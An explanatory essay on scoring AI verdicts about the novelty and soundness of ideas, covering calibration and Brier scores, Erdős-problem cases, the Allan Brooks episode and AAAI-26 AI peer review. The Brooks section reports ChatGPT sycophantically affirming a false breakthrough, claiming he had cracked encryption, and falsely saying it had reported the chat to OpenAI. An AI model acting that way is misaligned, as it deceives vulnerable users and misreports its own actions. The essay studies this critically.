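# Can AI research assistants give calibrated verdicts on the novelty and soundness of ideas?

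## What a calibrated verdict on an idea is and how it is scored

A verdict on an idea is a stated judgement of it, such as a grade, a probability, a yes or no, or a plain sentence like "this argument holds up". It usually addresses whether the idea is new and whether it is right. Scientists have long asked colleagues and referees for verdicts. Now they and amateurs with their own theories also ask large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run and write up studies with little human input, also need verdicts to choose which of their ideas to try.

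A wrong yes and a wrong no cause different kinds of harm. After a wrong yes, someone spends weeks or years on an idea that fails or that someone else has already published. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and many were listed as "open" although solutions had already been published. Sawhney and Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that mathematicians put futile effort into such problems. A wrong no is harder to notice because the researcher drops the idea, and usually nobody learns that it was good.

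How sure a person needs to be depends on how these losses compare. If pursuing a bad idea wastes an amount A, dropping a good one forfeits an amount B, and the idea has probability p of being good, then pursuing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)A and dropping it has an expected loss of pB. Pursuing is therefore better whenever p is above A/(A + B). A student who risks one week for a result worth nine weeks should go ahead at any probability above 10%, while a laboratory that risks nine months for a result worth one month should hold out for 90%. An assistant rarely has the value of A or B, which is a good reason to ask it for a probability instead of a yes or no, provided that about 70% of the ideas it rates at 70% turn out to be good.

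### Novelty and soundness

Novelty is how far an idea goes beyond what people have already published. Soundness is whether an idea's reasoning, mathematics and evidence support its claims. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notion of soundness to train a model to criticise papers. It treats soundness as the most important and most objective thing a reviewer judges, and sets aside interest and clarity as more subjective.

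An idea can be novel or sound without being both. NeurIPS's *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), written for a large machine learning conference, give the example of a linear classifier, which sorts items with a single straight boundary and so cannot separate two classes whose true boundary is curved. An author can prove this rigorously, and the result is important, but it would not surprise readers in the field. A paper arguing instead that a linear classifier will follow any curve if it sees enough data would be new but wrong.

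Review forms therefore have separate questions for novelty and soundness. AISTATS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), for a conference on AI and statistics, list four grades of novelty, from "ground-breaking" down to known results or trivial extensions of them, while the soundness item mainly separates minor errors from major ones. A reviewer who calls a result known or incremental must name the earlier publication, and one who finds errors must give the details. A reviewer who calls a result new does not have to give matching evidence, and it is hard to see what the form could require. A judge can support an unfavourable verdict by citing a paper or a faulty line, which the author can check in minutes. A favourable verdict mostly means that the judge looked and found no earlier publication or error, so its worth depends on how hard the judge looked.

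### Four standards to check a verdict against

Nobody can call a verdict right or wrong without something to compare it with. Researchers use four standards, all of them imperfect.

Expert ratings are the easiest to collect, because they exist for every field and conferences produce thousands of them. But experts disagree. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that two independent committees at NeurIPS 2021 reached different acceptance decisions on 23% of the papers they both considered. So when a model and a single expert differ, the expert may be wrong. Averaging several ratings removes some of the noise, but it doesn't correct errors that the whole field shares.

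A literature search can show that an idea is not new by finding one earlier paper, but finding none never quite proves that the idea is new. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which describes a large AI-guided run through open problems in analysis, gives two reasons a searcher can miss prior work: the earlier author used different terminology, or the result follows from a more general theorem that never mentions it. Both are common with Erdős problems. In December 2025, a team at Google DeepMind and several universities ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini model, on 700 Erdős problems marked as open on Bloom's list. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that one problem had already been answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved it. The team's count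 of new solutions fell from nine to five because of what they found in the literature, not because of mathematical mistakes. Searching for earlier work and checking the intended meaning of each problem took longer than anything else in the project.

Calling an idea new always means that nobody has found an earlier version of it so far. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, which has about two dozen entries where somebody found comparable literature only after the AI system had produced its answer. For problem 728, a forum user with a strong record of finding such papers searched and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) still leaves open the possibility that an earlier solution exists, because no search can rule one out.

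In most of science, the final test of an idea is an experiment. Experiments are slow, and in some fields a failure is expensive. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this expense is why biologists and medical researchers favour ideas that are likely to succeed. Experiments are also noisy. A study is conventionally designed to have a 5% chance of reporting an effect that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If 100 ideas are tested this way and 20 of them are true, the studies will on average confirm 16 of the true ideas, miss four, and confirm four false ones, so eight of the 100 outcomes used to score verdicts will be wrong.

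Formal proof avoids this noise, but it is available only in mathematics and parts of computing. An author writes the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks each step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open question about prime numbers, which he found working with Anthropic's model Claude and released as a Lean formalization, reportedly of about 17 million lines.

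The checker certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a human reader has to decide whether that statement matches what people meant. In September 2026 OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added force, and Liu notes a dispute over whether the formal version matches the informal problem. Aletheia's answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose, had the same difficulty. Feng and colleagues judged 63 of them technically correct but found that 50 of those solved a reading of the problem that Erdős plainly had not intended, often a trivial one.

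Formal proof also doesn't establish novelty. Aletheia found a simple, correct counterexample for Erdős problem 397, and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and the prover Aristotle independently found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) explains why a theorem's absence from Mathlib, the large public library of Lean mathematics, doesn't show that it is new. Many trivial theorems are missing because nobody bothered to add them, and many published ones are missing because nobody has formalized them yet.

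### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Given a standard for judging ideas, a judge's verdicts can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so about 70% of the ideas that a judge gives a 70% chance of being sound turn out to be sound. Discrimination means giving better verdicts to better ideas. Calibration can only be measured over many verdicts, so if an assistant gives an idea 70% and the idea fails, that failure alone doesn't show whether the assistant is calibrated.

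People are often badly calibrated about their own work. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked authors at the same 2021 conference how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was about 70%, but the conference accepted about 26% of submissions.

The usual score for stated probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form it is the mean squared difference between what the judge said and what happened:

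Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − yₙ)²

Here N is the number of ideas, pₙ is the stated probability that idea n is sound, and yₙ is 1 if it proves sound and 0 if not. A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, the worst score. Brier's original version also added the squared error of the probability given to "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's. A verdict in words has to be converted to a probability before anyone can score it this way, and there is no agreed probability for "promising".

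Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed. Suppose a judge believes that an idea has probability p of being sound but reports q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so the judge gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A judge who believes 20% but reports 80% to be encouraging has an expected score of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, compared with 0.16 for reporting 20%.

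A single number still hides which of the two virtues a judge lacks. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets them out:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the parts, sort the ideas into groups that received the same stated probability.

- Reliability is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of the group that proved sound, averaged over all the ideas. The name misleads, because a high value is bad. It measures miscalibration, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge.
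- Resolution is the squared gap between the share of each group that proved sound and the share among all the ideas, averaged in the same way. It measures discrimination, and since it carries a minus sign, more of it lowers the score.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate: the share of ideas that are in fact sound, before anyone judges them. It depends on the ideas alone. It peaks at 0.25, when half of them are sound.

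Take 100 ideas of which 20 are sound, so that uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and four judges.

| What the judge says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every idea | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 20% for every idea | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 70% for 20 ideas (14 sound), 7.5% for the other 80 (6 sound) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.0975 |
| 90% for the same 20 ideas, 50% for the other 80 | 0.1525 | 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

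The judge who always says 80% overestimates by 60 points on average, which gives the 0.36 (0.6²) in the reliability column. The judge who always says 20%, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but useless, because good and bad ideas get the same verdict. Brier had already shown that the base rate is the best constant forecast. Siegert builds on this to set a minimum requirement that a useful forecaster score below the uncertainty term, which means having more resolution than miscalibration.

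The judge in the third row is better at telling sound ideas from unsound ones. This judge picks out 20 ideas and gives each a 70% chance of being sound, which is correct because 14 of them are. The other 80 include six sound ideas, so each gets 7.5%. The judge in the bottom row sorts the ideas into the same two groups but inflates the probabilities to 90% and 50%. The resulting score of 0.25 is worse than that of the judge who says 20% for every idea, and is the same as one would get by saying 50% every time. This fault is easier to repair than an inability to tell ideas apart. Anyone with a record of the judge's past verdicts can learn to read 90% as 70% and 50% as 7.5%, and so recover the score of 0.0975. Relabelling cannot help the judges in the first two rows, because they do not distinguish between ideas.

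A little overconfidence can cancel real skill. In an artificial example of Siegert's, an event has one of six equally likely true probabilities: 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster states the first five exactly but says 100% whenever the truth is 55%. Reliability is then 0.034 and resolution 0.029, so someone who said 30% every time would score better. An assistant that is sensible about most ideas but declares certainty about the better ones can lose its advantage in much the same way.

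When each group contains few ideas, chance variation in the outcomes looks like both miscalibration and discrimination. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts, the usual estimates of both terms were about a tenth too high. Errors in the standard that verdicts are scored against also affect the score. A judge who knew for certain which of the 100 ideas were sound would score 0.08 rather than 0 against the experiments described earlier, because eight of their outcomes were wrong. That is close to the 0.0975 scored by the judge in the third row.

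### Base rates

How far to trust an approval also depends on the base rate of sound claims. Suppose that 1,000 people claim a breakthrough and ten of them are right. A critic, human or machine, approves 95% of the sound claims, or 9.5 on average. If the critic also approves 20% of the 990 unsound claims, or 198, the probability that an approved claim is sound is 9.5/(9.5 + 198), or about 5%. If the critic approves only 1% of the unsound claims, or 9.9 on average, that probability rises to about 49%.

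So how the critic treats bad ideas matters far more here than how it treats good ones. Raising the approval rate for sound claims from 95% to 100% would leave the share of the lenient critic's approvals that are right at about 5%. The proportion of sound ideas in the group matters just as much. If the same critic judged the earlier 100 ideas, of which 20 are sound, it would approve 19 sound ones and 16 unsound ones, and 54% of its approvals would be right. An assistant's track record on papers by professionals is therefore a poor guide to how to read its praise for an amateur's theory of everything.

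Aletheia's verifier, a step in which the model checks its own proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 of the agent's answers to the 700 problems as potentially correct. The mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, and 13 of the 63 solved the problem as Erdős meant it. Eight of the 13 already had a solution in the literature, which leaves five apparently new. A user who took the verifier's approval in that run to mean "new and right" would have been correct for one in forty of the graded answers. Feng and colleagues had too few experts to grade the answers that the verifier rejected, so we don't know how many of those were good.

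Rare successes also make it misleading to score verdicts by the most natural measure, the percentage that are correct. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were 96.6% accurate, according to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996). G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley was still the better forecaster, because 28 of his 100 tornado warnings came true when tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2% of occasions, while a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have given no warnings at all. Similarly, an assistant that rejected all 1,000 claimed breakthroughs would be 99% accurate but would miss all ten that mattered.

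### Grades and comparisons

Many assistants give a rank or a grade instead of a probability, so their verdicts have to be scored with other measures. AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. In the table above, the judges with constant answers have an AUC of 0.5. The other two both have 0.81 because they put the ideas in the same order. AUC depends only on that order, so it measures discrimination but not whether the stated numbers are inflated.

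Researchers often report macro-F1 when ideas are graded on a scale. For each grade, precision is the share of ideas the model gave that grade that belonged there, and recall is the share of ideas belonging there that the model gave that grade. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for all grades, on a scale from 0 to 100, so rare grades count as much as common ones. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, grade the novelty of research ideas from 1 to 5. Its F1 values for the five grades were 0, 3.0, 48.3, 24.3 and 0, for an average of 15.1. A model with an F1 of 0 on two of the five grades cannot average above 60, whatever its F1 on the other three.

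Accuracy also depends on whether the model grades one idea alone (pointwise judging) or picks the better of two (pairwise judging). Bao and colleagues asked language models to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel. The models were near chance when they graded each hypothesis separately and somewhat better, at 53% to 61% correct, when they compared the pair directly. But the better of two ideas may still be bad, so a researcher deciding whether to spend a year on a single idea needs a pointwise verdict, which seems harder to give.

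Sycophancy and central tendency are recurring faults in such verdicts and are easy to confuse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user appears to want, which training on human approval may encourage. Central tendency is a judge's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Either could produce a 7 out of 10 for a weak idea. One way to tell them apart is to resubmit the idea as the work of a rival whom the user hopes to refute. A sycophantic judge will lower the grade, while a judge with central tendency will give another 7, and will probably give an excellent idea a 7 too. Brier noted in 1950 that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 and 100%, which a judge with central tendency avoids.

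## Amateur theorists told they had made a breakthrough

Sycophancy is most harmful to people who cannot check an answer themselves. In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, that he had founded a new branch of mathematics. Brooks had dropped out of high school and had no training in computer science. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) follows the episode almost day by day. Brooks later sued OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes many of the messages. The complaint gives only Brooks's side, and OpenAI had not filed a defence by March 2026.

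### Fifty requests for a reality check

On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He then suggested that numbers might change over time and acquire new properties. Within 36 messages of his first question, ChatGPT placed him ahead of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT brought up Leonardo da Vinci's lack of formal education.

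ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and proposed tests of it. The first was the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. ChatGPT guided Brooks through running code that he could not read, so he depended on ChatGPT to interpret the results. By the evening of 8 May, ChatGPT was describing the theory as worth patenting, and soon afterwards it said the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments.

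Brooks still had doubts, and on 13 May he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside the conversation. ChatGPT denied it. As evidence, it said that Brooks had cracked 1,024-bit encryption keys, though he had cracked none, and that his code would work just as well outside the chat. Two days later he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. One cryptography expert answered with some puzzles to solve, then stopped replying. On 19 May Brooks mentioned that his brother thought he was manic, and ChatGPT cited his requests for peer review and verification as signs that he was not.

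Brooks's lawyers count more than 300 hours of conversation over 21 days. They say he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance each time. Brooks gave Fortune a similar account, reported in *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (2026).

Fifty reassurances sound like a lot of evidence, but an approval is only informative if the judge would have withheld it from a bad idea. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

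odds after approval = odds before × P(approval if sound) / P(approval if unsound)

Suppose that a chatbot approves every sound theory and 98% of unsound ones. One approval multiplies the odds that a theory is right by 1/0.98, raising a 1% chance to about 1.02%. Fifty approvals from independent judges of this kind would raise it to only 2.7%. The approvals Brooks received were far from independent, since ChatGPT produced each one in a conversation already full of praise, so the later ones added almost no evidence.

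Brooks also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, and came away with two opposite impressions. The first time, he used leading prompts, and Gemini answered that if the theory were viable, it would be the work of a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". Although this statement was conditional, ChatGPT agreed with it wholeheartedly and Brooks took some comfort from it. On 24 May he opened a new chat and posed a neutral hypothetical. If someone had a mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with record efficiency, what were the odds that it was wrong? Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%" and suggested that ChatGPT was more likely to be mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks spent the next half hour passing messages between the two chatbots until ChatGPT conceded that the discoveries were fictitious.

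Gemini had taken no part in the three weeks of conversation, but its first answer still encouraged him, so asking a second model is not enough if the question is leading. Its second answer was correct, but it was about a type of claim, and Gemini could give it without examining chronoarithmics. Very few amateurs who make such claims have a real result, so rejecting the claims is nearly always right, but Gemini might well have given the same answer to an amateur who did have one.

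### Adler's analysis of the transcript

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety research, got Brooks's permission to study the whole transcript, which runs to more than a million words, and published his analysis in October 2025. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* describes how Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released in research with MIT. Each classifier is a language model instructed to check whether part of a conversation shows a particular behaviour.

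*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the first version of these tools, a set of 25 classifiers. Some detect broad signs of trouble across a conversation, such as dependence on the model for emotional support. Twenty narrower ones detect specific cues, including six in the assistant's messages, such as using pet names or mirroring the user.

More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Milton gives the figures as 86% and 91% and adds that they come from one conversation of more than 200 messages, so they may not hold for the whole transcript.

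These classifiers measure the manner of a reply and do not check the mathematics. A high rate of agreement would not be a fault if the user were right, and neither Milton nor Landymore gives the rate in ordinary conversations for comparison. The figure for uniqueness is harder to excuse, because whether a theorem is true does not depend on how special its author is. The classifiers can also be wrong about individual conversations, and their developers recommend them for describing general patterns. Their practical advantage is that they can show that an assistant has stopped disagreeing without anyone having to evaluate a new theory of numbers. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, that OpenAI had the means to detect the excessive validation but had not connected the signal to its other safety measures.

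Adler also found that ChatGPT made false statements about itself. After the theory collapsed, Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report its own behaviour, and it repeatedly told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review. These assurances were convincing enough that Adler asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT could now do this, and OpenAI confirmed that it could not.

So asking an assistant whether it is flattering you is a weak test. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that ChatGPT can explain why it is wrong to encourage a user's delusions and still go on encouraging them. Something like this happened to Brooks, who asked ChatGPT if it realised what a "hype man" it had become. ChatGPT agreed, but continued the praise.

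### How common such cases are

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of harmful validation in ordinary use. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, analysed with Clio, a tool that labels and summarises conversations without showing researchers the users' words. One measure, "reality distortion potential", is whether a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about the world. The researchers say "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user believed or did afterwards.

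Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe reality distortion potential. In the clearest examples, Claude validated stories of persecution or claims to a grand spiritual identity, using emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED". Praise for an imaginary breakthrough in physics or mathematics could distort someone's beliefs in the same way, but the overall rate doesn't measure how often amateur theorists receive such praise.

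That rate could be high even though the overall figure is low. If one conversation in 500 concerned an amateur's own theory and a tenth of those went badly wrong, they would add only one case per 5,000 conversations to the total, but a person with a new theory would still face a 10% risk. Counting conversations also understates long episodes, because three weeks like Brooks's may amount to a few very long chats.

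Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They do not claim to know why. One possibility is that the mix of people giving feedback changed.

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. This problem is related to false breakthroughs, but the estimate doesn't measure how common they are, since a person can believe a chatbot's wrong verdict on a theorem without being ill, and most people with symptoms of mania aren't working on a theorem.

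A false verdict can last for months. Brooks now helps run a support group that had more than 200 members by January 2026. One member, Joe Alary, came to believe through his chatbot that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. Over five months he spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He then hired programmers to build an interface for his work. They had to use what he sent them and had no reason to flatter him, and Milton reports that they found only meaningless blocks of pseudo-code.

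### Why assistants praise weak ideas

Training explains much of this behavior. Developers collect human ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the assistant so its answers score higher. If people tend to prefer agreement, the assistant learns to agree. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that models are rewarded for matching the responses people like.

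Sharma and colleagues' feedback data gives direct evidence that people do like them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The team also tested a preference model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher. Modern training also uses written principles and synthetic data, but human feedback is still central.

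In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in a way that made it markedly more flattering, then withdrew the update after users complained. When Brooks asked his question about pi roughly a week later, the model was still especially agreeable, so withdrawing the update evidently didn't remove the tendency.

A second cause is the cue that the work belongs to the user. The classic experiment, from 2023, has the same lead author as *Who's in Charge?*. The researchers had several assistants comment on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and varied only what the user said about the text. The comments were more positive when users said they had written the text or liked it, and more negative when they said they had not written it or disliked it. Those models are long obsolete, but the design is still the right one because the work stays the same, so any change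 in the verdict must come from the cue.

Evidence about newer models comes mostly from a different kind of test. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with signs of delusion and had this persona talk to several chatbots. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model resisted them. OpenAI designed GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, to be less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Milton reports the company's claim that later changes cut improper responses to users in mental distress by 65% to 80%.

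This progress may not carry over fully to verdicts on ideas. A model can recognise a delusional statement from its tone and content, but the error in a plausible theory may be one wrong line in ten pages. A model that misses that line has no reason to object, however willing it is to disagree. To measure the authorship effect in a current model, researchers would need to reuse the 2023 design with new manuscripts, some sound and some flawed, submitting each once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's.

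Long conversations can also reinforce praise. A language model generates each reply from the text before it, so after 100 messages celebrating a discovery, another celebration is a likely continuation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats. In April 2025 it also expanded ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use details from a user's earlier conversations. A new chat therefore no longer started from nothing, and Brooks had told ChatGPT that he felt destined for something greater. Nolan notes that Adler's recommendations to AI companies include prompting users to end long sessions and start new ones.

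### A reality check in a fresh session

If those are the causes, a user can try to remove them before asking for a verdict. The pseudonymous researcher eggsyntax (2025) published a procedure for doing this on the forum LessWrong in September, in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. The post begins with warning signs, many of which match Brooks's case: a discussion of more than eight turns, new terminology, no earlier publications in the field, and assurances that the user is not crazy or that doubt confirms the discovery.

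The user takes the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, preferably through a new account, or else with memory and personalization switched off. This removes the earlier praise and the record of what the user hopes for from the model's context. The user attaches a document containing the key claims and evidence, and the prompt asks for a critical analysis of "the attached project", which doesn't reveal whose project it is. The model must summarise the project, judge its validity and novelty, check the mathematics, and finish with an email to the author.

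There is a little evidence for hiding authorship beyond the 2023 experiment. One person who replied to the post had asked models to evaluate their grant application but said only that they were involved in the grant process, so that the models could assume they were an evaluator rather than the applicant. The feedback seemed better than after a plain request, but they had tried this only a handful of times. Brooks's second approach to Gemini worked after he removed the leading language, but he also started a new chat and changed the question, so we can't tell which change mattered.

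The prompt also mentions both people who do interesting new research with language models and people who only believe that they do. The model has to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability at every step, which should make it harder to build a case for the first explanation that comes along. Balance between the two possibilities is important because a prompt can also make a verdict more negative. Another person in the replies had GPT-5 Pro revise a long speculative text many times and never read the final version. GPT-5 Pro then ranked that text above several well-known essays. When the prompt instead described the task as filtering out spam from cranks, the text was judged to be crank work.

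The user decides how much weight to give the answer before reading it, much as a researcher might decide what an experiment's results will mean before running it. Otherwise it is easy to welcome praise and explain away criticism. When someone objected that engaging with the model's arguments would be more useful, eggsyntax replied that people in this position have usually had plenty of feedback on details but no judgement of the idea as a whole.

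The post warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may talk the user out of believing it, and against long discussions with the new chatbot, which may also begin to flatter the user. Brooks took the criticism back to ChatGPT, which at first defended the theory. He gave up the theory because he took each rebuttal back to Gemini, but someone who stopped after ChatGPT's first reply would have been worse off than before.

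Nobody in the discussion reported more than a few trials of the whole procedure. In the most detailed one, a reader submitted a self-described "crank-flavored" essay that presents ageing as a side effect of how the body suppresses cancer. The reader used the prompt and added a request to search the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay valid "to a very large extent" and praised it lavishly. GPT-5 Thinking rated its validity moderate to high and its novelty moderate, with a 5% probability that the thesis was largely wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 out of 10 for novelty, on the grounds that biologists had studied the trade-off between cancer and ageing for decades. The reader thought Claude's answer was the closest to fair.

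All three models have since been replaced by newer ones. The trial also can't show which answer was right, because there was no independent verdict on the essay. It does show that the models' answers differed widely even with the prompt, mainly on novelty and in tone. The post's author concluded that Gemini slipped into sycophancy despite the prompt, and planned to stop recommending it. There is also no record of how often ideas given 5% or 55% in this way turn out to be right, so a user should not take the probabilities as calibrated.

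After a favourable answer, the next step in the post is to state a specific, testable and quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could refute it, and publicly record the predictions before the experiment begins. This step is more reliable because the result no longer depends on a model's opinion. Charlie Steiner raised the first serious objection to it, replying that plenty of good science does not fit this description, including observational studies, new instruments, and simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones. He feared that readers would feel bludgeoned by unrealistic standards, and he suggested asking whether they know the current state of their field and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to others.

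eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the stricter wording. If the post allowed exceptions, people whom a chatbot had fooled would simply assume that their own theory was one. That is probably true, and the policy has a cost. Another reader came across the post while deep in a project that fitted its warning signs, and felt "crushed and humiliated". The reader carried on with the project in a state of dread, wrote to experts who never answered, and eventually decided that peer review was the only way to get a real evaluation. Nothing in the account settles whether the ideas were good.

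The author found the idea of discouraging a future Feynman horrifying, but said that models using the prompt still tended to give projects the benefit of the doubt. This leniency is reassuring for unconventional researchers but less so for amateurs like Brooks, because it would also let more weak theories through. One reader replied that the benefit of the doubt may go to the wrong ideas. A promising idea may look foolish at first, even to experts, while the typical chatbot-assisted theory sounds clever but fails on inspection, so a model that relies on first impressions would misjudge both.

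The same reader also objected that the prompt has the model judge whether an idea is valid and new, but not whether anyone needs it. A correct and original result can still interest nobody, so the model should also have to name the field that would find the problem useful and the experts working on it. The author deliberately left out importance, considering it more subjective than validity or novelty. But someone deciding whether to spend another year on a theory eventually has to consider importance, because the less a correct result would be worth, the more confident they need to be that the theory is correct before risking the year.

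## AI reviews of every paper at the AAAI-26 conference

A conference can remove most of the cues that encouraged ChatGPT to flatter Allan Brooks, because the model reads an anonymous paper, never talks to the author, and gets the same instructions every time. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) built a system like this for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, which reviewed papers between August and November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day. The conference had received about 30,000 submissions, twice as many as the year before, and its committee had nearly tripled to more than 28,000 people.

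The AI review gave no score or recommendation. AAAI (2025) had promised this when it announced the pilot, and had also promised that the system would not replace any human reviewer. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* adds that the review would not estimate a paper's chance of acceptance, and that people would still make the subjective judgements. Authors received a summary followed by detailed lists of strengths and weaknesses, which contained many small verdicts in prose but no overall verdict that anyone could score.

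People made every decision, though some read the AI review first. In Phase 1, each paper had an AI review and at least two human reviews. AAAI told senior committee members to read all of them before recommending whether the paper should go on to Phase 2, where it would get more human reviewers. Ordinary reviewers saw the AI review only after writing their own. If a paper was rejected in Phase 1, its authors received the AI review with the rejection and could not respond to it.

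So a review without a score could still have contributed to a rejection. The closest evidence is from a survey, in which 13.8% of committee respondents agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper and 55.6% disagreed. But ordinary reviewers filled out about nine in ten of the committee's questionnaires on AI reviews. The senior members who made the Phase 1 recommendations may have relied on the AI review more or less than ordinary reviewers did.

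### How the system reviewed a paper

The system ran on GPT-5, the most capable model OpenAI offered at the time. It first converted each PDF into a second, text-based version with the equations written out as code and the tables laid out in a regular structure. In early tests the model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so every later stage received both versions. Five stages then examined the paper:

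- Story: the problem, the gap the authors see in earlier work, their main contribution, and whether the evidence supports their account.
- Presentation: clarity, organisation and readability.
- Evaluations: the datasets, the measures, the statistics, and the baselines, meaning the rival methods with which the authors compare their own. The model could run Python code here.
- Correctness: equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python available.
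- Significance: how the paper compares with related work, which the model looked for with a web search tool.

Each stage also received the instructions and findings of the stages before it. The model then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual problems, and wrote a final version. Before letting the system finish, the team ran the five stages on 30% of the papers and inspected the results by hand.

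A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing parts and anything that revealed who the authors were. People read every review it flagged. But o4-mini did not have the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was correct. GPT-5 did that in the self-critique stage, when it checked its own work. Aletheia's verifier, which passed 137 fundamentally flawed answers to Erdős problems, worked in a similar way.

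The team found one error among the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews, a real paper listed with the wrong venue. They ran the reviews through GPTZero, a commercial detection tool, then checked by hand the ten citations it flagged. The check covered whether the cited work existed, but not whether it was relevant to the paper under review.

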